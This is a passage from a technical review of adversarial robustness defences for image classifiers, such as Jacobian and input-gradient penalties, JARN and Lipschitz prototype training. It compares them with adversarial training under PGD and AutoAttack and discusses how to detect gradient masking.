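Hoffman and colleagues perturbed their training images with a single FGSM step of random size between 0 and 0.01. The largest step changes a pixel by about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. Their PGD test on MNIST allowed changes of up to 32 grey levels, more than twelve times as large.

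Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.28. DeepFool needed an average length of about 1.9 to fool Jakubovitz and Giryes' undefended digit network. If margins were similar here, the perturbed training images stayed well inside their original regions, and training on them would have done little to move the network's boundaries. A single-step attack is also a poor substitute for PGD, which Mądry and colleagues had already used for adversarial training in 2017.

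Jakubovitz and Giryes instead added adversarial examples to each training batch, using DeepFool to make them for MNIST. The result depended heavily on the proportion added. With 10% of the images perturbed, the average DeepFool perturbation was 23.7% of the image's length. With 50% it was 18.7%, which is worse than with no defence. They say their main comparison uses the best proportion in each case, but its MNIST figure is 22.4%, so the baseline was slightly weaker than the best they had found.

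On CIFAR-10, the paper's adversarial training lengthened the perturbations only from 1.21% to 1.23% of the image's length, so it is a weak benchmark for other defences. Yet it added 2.6 percentage points when combined with the Jacobian penalty and 2.0 when combined with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. It is unclear why it nearly doubled the effect of these two defences when it did almost nothing alone.

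The comparisons between penalties are more informative, because they don't depend on this baseline. They do still depend on the attacks.

### Noise and attacks come apart on ImageNet

Hoffman and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, once without the penalty and once at each of three strengths. The penalty improved accuracy under PGD and CW attacks but made no visible difference under random noise. They describe these results as preliminary, with one training run for each setting.

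This fits poorly with the simple argument for the penalty. To first order, if $g$ is the gradient of a logit gap, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ typically changes that gap by $\sigma\|g\|_2$, while an attack of length $r$ can reduce it by $r\|g\|_2$. A smaller gradient at the same gap should therefore help equally against both. With flat boundaries, doubling every margin would double the noise level at which accuracy drops to any given value.

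Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network was already robust to noise without the penalty. That can explain why the penalty brought no gain at low noise levels, but not at higher ones. Any network's accuracy eventually falls as the noise grows, and wider margins with flat boundaries should delay that fall.

A more plausible explanation is that the two tests examine different distances from the image. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about 39. Attacks on undefended networks succeed at much shorter distances, such as 0.024 for Ford and colleagues' attack on a photograph of a panda. The penalty may flatten the logits close to each image, where the attacks search, but have little effect on the slopes further out, where the noisy copies land. The margins would then have grown while the share of noisy copies that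 keep their label stayed the same, and the penalty would be protecting the network without enlarging its regions as measured by a noise test.

Gradient masking would produce the same pattern, as it did in the ImageNet defences that Ford and colleagues tested. If the penalty mainly made PGD and CW less effective, the boundaries could be as close to the images as before. A stronger attack on the same networks could help distinguish these explanations. The gain should persist if the margins grew, and shrink if PGD and CW had missed nearby adversarial examples.

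## Comparison with adversarial training under stronger attacks

Derivative penalties shrink the gradients that FGSM and PGD follow, so their apparent robustness may come from gradient masking. According to *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, several earlier defences built on small gradients relied on masking, and researchers are now sceptical of new ones.

### Recognising gradient masking

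Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made with a single FGSM step. It correctly classified 94.5% of FGSM-perturbed test images, more than its 91.7% on clean images. When the images were perturbed with 20 steps of PGD under the same limit of 8/255, it classified 0.01% correctly. Its loss surface was so jagged that the gradient at an image was little help in finding nearby adversarial examples.

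Masking can also affect a few images in an undefended network. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ten steps of PGD, and the network still classified 0.25% of the images correctly. The average L1 norm of the loss gradient was 0.030 on images where the attack failed and 3,021 where it succeeded. They cite this as evidence that small gradients are associated with robustness. But AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.00%, so the images with small gradients on which PGD had failed were still vulnerable to a stronger attack.

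A penalty at the training images could produce the same effect on a large scale, because the penalty can be low even if the loss rises steeply a short distance away.

Several checks can expose this:

- **More steps.** Accuracy under PGD should level off as the number of steps grows. If it is still falling, the reported figure is too high.
- **Larger perturbations.** Accuracy should approach zero as the limit grows, because a large enough change can turn any image into any other.
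- **Attacks without gradients.** The Boundary attack, for example, starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original, using only the labels the network returns. If such an attack succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients are misleading.
- **Transfer.** The attacker computes adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on the defended one. These should work less well than a direct attack. If they work better, something is wrong with the direct attack.

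Passing the transfer check is weak evidence, because a direct attack can beat a transferred one and still be far from the best possible. AutoAttack covers much of the list in one procedure. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) summarises its results on 49 deterministic defences, where robust accuracy fell below the published claim by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

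### Gradients that look like images

Chan and colleagues propose a defence, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks (JARN), that changes the pattern of a gradient instead of its size. Their "Jacobian" is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, an array the size of one image, not the input-output Jacobian. In adversarially trained networks, this gradient tends to look like a rough copy of the input image. Chan and colleagues asked whether training a network to produce this resemblance would make it robust.

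The method is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here, a small adaptor layer converts the classifier's loss gradient for a slightly noisy training image to the range of pixel values, and the discriminator classifies the result as real or generated. The classifier is trained both to label images correctly and to make the discriminator classify its converted gradients as real images. Because the adaptor can rescale the gradient, this second training term does not require the gradient to be small.

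The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | 95.7% | 28.3% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| JARN with one-step adversarial training | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

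JARN alone fails the first check. Its accuracy falls by nearly half each time the number of steps doubles and shows no sign of levelling off at 20 steps. The 15.5% figure is therefore only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, which is probably much lower.

The combination with one-step adversarial training looks better, and Chan and colleagues say that it exceeds the seven-step baseline. Its lead under 20-step PGD is 0.8 points. Between 10 and 20 steps, however, it lost 5.1 points while the baseline lost 1.4, so a somewhat longer attack could easily reverse the order. The combination does train faster, taking 294 seconds per epoch compared with 704 for the baseline.

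Chan and colleagues conclude from a transfer test that JARN does not rely on gradient masking. The network classified 17.4% of the images correctly when the adversarial examples were made on a second JARN network, and 15.5% when it was attacked directly. The direct attack was stronger, so JARN passes the test, but only narrowly. Full access to the network gave an attacker little advantage over no access, so the test provides little evidence that the direct attack was close to its best.

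On MNIST, JARN kept 98.1% accuracy when PGD could change every pixel by up to 0.3, and increasing the attack from 5 steps to 40 made no difference. This robustness could be real if the network learned to threshold its input, as Mądry and colleagues' digit network probably did. But extra steps would also make no difference if the attack were stuck at a zero gradient, and the reported transfer tests don't rule that out for MNIST because they used CIFAR-10.

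The theoretical argument for JARN is also weaker than it looks. It uses a theorem by Etmann and colleagues on $g$, the gradient of the gap between the two highest logits:

$$\Delta_1(x) \leq \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|_2} + \frac{C}{\|g\|_2},$$

where $\Delta_1$ is the first-order margin and $C$ is a positive constant. The first term on the right is larger when the gradient points in the same direction as the image. But this is an upper limit on the margin. Better alignment raises the ceiling and guarantees nothing about the margin underneath it.

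Shaping gradients can still produce robustness to AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an ImageNet network so that the gradient of a single logit matched the image's edges, where brightness changes sharply. The training term depends only on the gradient's direction. This network kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. Each gradient is a row of the input-output Jacobian, so this is evidence that the direction of the rows matters as well as their size.

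The result depended on small details. When they tried to align the loss gradient instead, training did not converge. When they used the absolute value of the logit gradient, the network learned a gradient that had the right magnitude at each pixel but flipped sign rapidly from one pixel to the next. This satisfied the training term without making the network robust.

### Estimated bounds for single images

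Chris Finlay and Adam Oberman, who wrote *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, tried to support an input-gradient penalty with a bound for each image. Let $m$ be the probability the network gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. The label can't change within a distance $\varepsilon$ if

$$m(x) - \omega(\varepsilon) \geq \varepsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_*.$$

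Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm used to measure the perturbation, and $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the largest error that a linear approximation of $m$ can make, in the attacker's favour, within a distance $\varepsilon$ of any image. Suppose the lead $m$ is 0.8, its gradient has norm 0.5, and $\omega(1.0)$ is 0.2. Then $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ is more than $1.0 \times 0.5$, so the image is safe up to a distance of 1.0. If $\omega(1.0)$ were 0.4, the condition would fail even with the same gradient.

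A network therefore needs a large lead, a small gradient and a small linearisation error to get a good bound. This is also why raising the softmax temperature doesn't help, since it shrinks the lead along with the gradient.

Nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a network of realistic size, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling perturbations and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest errors. This estimate is a heuristic, and it fails in their own data. For a CIFAR-10 network with a weak penalty, the estimated bounds imply that an attack limited to 2/255 can cause an error rate of at most 19.4%, but their attacks caused 24.9%.

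Their way of computing the penalty may matter more than the bound. Double backpropagation differentiates the gradient at the image itself. Finlay and Oberman instead move the image a short distance $h$ along the unit vector $d$ in the direction of the gradient, and penalise the squared rate of change of the loss $\ell$:

$$\left(\frac{\ell(x + hd) - \ell(x)}{h}\right)^2.$$

This needs two ordinary backward passes. It penalises the slope of the loss and some of its curvature between the two points. For L-infinity attacks, they replace $d$ with the signs of the gradient, scaled to length one, which approximates a penalty on the squared L1 norm of the gradient.

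They attacked 1,000 images with PGD, CW, the Boundary attack and LogBarrier, whose search is not limited to the area near the original image, and kept the shortest successful perturbation for each image. PGD found the shortest perturbation for most images, but the other attacks found it for a significant minority, so using PGD alone would have overstated the networks' robustness.

Under attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, accuracy was 41.3% for the network with the stronger penalty, 54.0% for the adversarially trained network and 1.1% for an undefended network. The paper's text gives the advantage of adversarial training as "about 5%", but in its results the advantage is 12.7 percentage points at this limit and 1.7 at 2/255. The penalised network was more accurate than the adversarially trained one on clean images (91.0% against 83.7%) and trained in 5 hours instead of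 12.

The average adversarial distance in the L2 norm was 0.81 with the penalty and 0.74 with adversarial training. The comparison is unfair because the adversarial training used L-infinity perturbations while the penalty was designed for L2, and because this version of the penalty reduced clean accuracy to 79.7%.

### An ImageNet result close to adversarial training

The strongest evidence for a derivative penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network that uses smooth activation functions, with the loss

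$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ is the attacker's limit, and $\sigma = 0.225$ converts that limit to the scale of the network's input. The penalty uses the L1 norm, the dual of the attacker's L-infinity norm, and it never uses a perturbed image.

They started from a pretrained network and trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at three L-infinity limits. The baseline is adversarial training with three PGD steps, using a recipe that was state of the art at the time.

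| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

Training with the Jacobian penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly over 60% of the computation. The gap in robust accuracy is smaller at the lower perturbation limits, although adversarial training at those limits might have widened it. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

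Checks for gradient masking suggest that the 51.58% result is unlikely to be due to a failure of the attack. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack (apart from Square Attack) changed its success rate by 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks changed it by 0.08 points. A direct PGD attack with 100 steps left 54% of images correctly classified, while examples transferred from the adversarially trained network left 63.6%. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation limit grew.

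On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a smaller network trained with the penalty had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for the same network trained adversarially. Both accuracies were about seven points lower than under 50-step PGD, so PGD overstated the robustness of the two networks about equally. The adversarially trained network may be a weak baseline, though, because its accuracy on clean images was only 69.8%, compared with 87.3% for Chan and colleagues' larger adversarially trained network.

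### Smooth activations

Earlier penalties on the loss gradient had done much worse on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the activation function was the cause and tested this on a ResNet-50. They replaced its ReLU units with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape, and briefly fine-tuned each network. They then trained separate copies with the penalty and with adversarial training.

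With ReLU, the penalised network kept 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. With GELU it kept 30.0%, and with SiLU 30.6%. The choice of activation hardly mattered for adversarial training, which gave 31.6%, 32.6% and 33.4% respectively. The ReLU network could not learn the task under a penalty of this strength. Its clean accuracy was also down to 16.9%, so masking does not explain its failure.

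The likely cause, which Varga and colleagues raised in 2017, is that differentiating the penalty misses the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient between activation regions. Adversarial training doesn't have this problem because it evaluates the loss at the perturbed image, which is across the boundaries between those regions.

The same explanation might account for Finlay and Oberman's moderate success with ReLU networks. Their penalty compares the loss at two points, so it is affected by some of the edges between them. Nobody has tested this directly, and their networks and datasets were different.

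The early Jacobian experiments by Hoffman and colleagues and by Jakubovitz and Giryes used ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, so they may have underestimated what a strong penalty can do with smooth units. The optimiser may also matter. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training collapsed, even in smooth networks, unless they used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate.

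### Beyond the training image

The main theoretical objection to these penalties is that they act only at the image, while the decision boundary is some distance away. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice.

The penalised and adversarially trained Swin Transformers have nearly the same gradient size and curvature at clean images. The average L2 norm of the loss gradient is 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. The average spectral norm of the Hessian, which measures curvature, is 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million after ordinary training. The penalty reduced curvature by about six orders of magnitude even though it contains no second derivatives. Yu and colleagues worried that curvature would outweigh any gain from a smaller gradient, but that did not happen in this network.

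The two networks differ further from the image. Along the path of a five-step PGD attack, the gradient and curvature rise faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The penalised network's loss is lower very close to the image but higher further away. This probably explains most of the 4.5 points by which it trails adversarial training, and it is what we would expect if the objection is right.

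### The loss gradient and the full Jacobian

None of this tests the Jacobian penalty itself. On ImageNet, a Frobenius penalty shrinks all thousand rows of the Jacobian, including those for classes that are never close to being predicted, so it might reduce clean accuracy more for the same robustness. But a network can't lower this penalty just by becoming overconfident, as it can with an input-gradient penalty.

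Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' network does not seem to have used that loophole. One reason may be that they trained it with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class a little below one and so discourages extreme confidence.

Combining a penalty with adversarial training also helps less than the early studies suggested. Jakubovitz and Giryes found that the combination nearly doubled the DeepFool distance on CIFAR-10 compared with the penalty alone. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned their adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty applied at the perturbed images, robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49% and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Longer training might have done more, but their baseline was already strong, unlike those in the early studies.

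### Recent tests of Jacobian norms

Tsyganov and colleagues tested the Frobenius penalty, their own two-to-infinity penalty and two others on a wide residual network. They used FGSM and PGD attacks with an L-infinity limit of 2/255, and ran PGD for only two steps.

Under PGD on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 11.7% with no defence, 13.3% with the Frobenius penalty and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity penalty. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4%. These are averages over three runs, and the two-to-infinity penalty's lead is larger than the spread between runs. Under FGSM on CIFAR-100, the Frobenius penalty gave slightly lower accuracy than no defence (23.5% compared with 24.4%).

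Two-step PGD is a very weak attack, yet it changed most of the predicted labels at a quarter of the usual CIFAR perturbation limit. More steps could only lower accuracy further. The experiment supports a ranking of the penalties at the strengths used, but none of the networks is robust in any useful sense. The comparison also does not include an adversarially trained network.

### Lipschitz training and certificates

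A proven limit on how fast the network's outputs can change would settle the question of masking, because a guarantee doesn't depend on any attack. Khan and colleagues pursue this with a classifier that first uses a network to map the image to a short vector, its embedding. It then compares the embedding with those of ten prototype images, one per class, and returns the class of the nearest.

The second part has a simple certificate. If the nearest prototype of the correct class is at a distance $d^+$ and the nearest of any other class at $d^-$, no movement of the embedding shorter than $(d^- - d^+)/2$ can change the label. Suppose the first part never stretches distances from the image by more than a factor $L$, known as its Lipschitz constant. Then no change to the image shorter than

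$$\frac{d^- - d^+}{2L}$$

can change the label either. With distances of 0.1 and 0.3 and an $L$ of 0.032, the certified radius is about 3.1.

The method keeps $L$ low by adding noise to each training image, measuring how far the embedding moves, and penalising movements above the target. This resembles a Jacobian penalty, but it acts over the length of the noise, not just at the image. A lower target doesn't automatically give a larger radius, because it also draws the prototypes closer together. Similarly, dividing all the logits by ten shrinks the Jacobian but also shrinks the gaps between the logits, so the radius stays the same.

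The training did not achieve its target stretch of 0.032. Among the noisy pairs that Khan and colleagues sampled, 25% exceeded the target on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, where the average stretch was 0.081. That average would give a radius of 1.2 in the example, but this radius is not guaranteed, because an attacker looks for the direction with the greatest stretch, not the average. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their classifier's robustness as empirical, not certified. Certifying it would require a limit on the stretch that holds by construction or is calculated on the finished network, like the layer-by-layer products described earlier.

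The method helped against attacks on MNIST. With perturbations limited to 0.20 per pixel, the Lipschitz-trained prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD, while every network without Lipschitz training was close to zero. The average L2 distance for CW rose from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, that distance was 0.194 both with and without Lipschitz training.

They also report that, in early experiments, they mistakenly let the attack maximise the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz term. That term weakened the attack, so the classifier looked much more robust than it was. Anyone who tests a network trained with a derivative penalty could make the same error by attacking the training objective instead of the classification loss.

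### Results at matched settings

The table compares each method with adversarial training from the same study, under the same perturbation limit and attack. All limits are in the L-infinity norm. Only comparisons within a row are fair, because datasets, networks and attacks differ between rows.

| Study and method | Data | Limit | Attack | Clean | Robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
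|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, JARN | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 93.9% | 15.5% | 87.3% | 45.9% |
| Finlay and Oberman, input-gradient | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Best of four | 91.0% | 41.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, input-gradient | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 77.7% | 39.6% | 69.8% | 42.1% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, input-gradient | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 77.8% | 51.6% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
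| Tsyganov and colleagues, Frobenius | CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | PGD, 2 steps | 75.7% | 13.3% | not run | not run |
| Khan and colleagues, Lipschitz | MNIST | 0.20 | PGD, 40 steps | 98.1% | 52.9% | not run | not run |

Adversarial training is more robust in every row that includes it. The penalised networks are more accurate on clean images in the same rows, so part of the difference may come from how each study balanced clean accuracy against robustness. On ImageNet, the clean accuracies are nearly equal, and adversarial training still has 4.5 points higher robust accuracy. A larger adversarially trained Swin Transformer, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list among the public models of 2024, reached 59.56% robust accuracy at the same limit and 78.53% accuracy on clean images.

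On the colour photographs, the penalties that gave substantial robustness also lowered clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, by 4.7 points in Finlay and Oberman's test and by 6.4 points on ImageNet and 11.6 on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. The Frobenius penalty in Tsyganov and colleagues' test did not lower clean accuracy but gave very little robustness. Chan and colleagues' input-gradient penalty raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 95.7% but gave no robustness, which suggests that it was too weak to matter. Jakubovitz and Giryes reported large gains on CIFAR-10 with no loss of clean accuracy, but none of these later tests on photographs reproduced that result.
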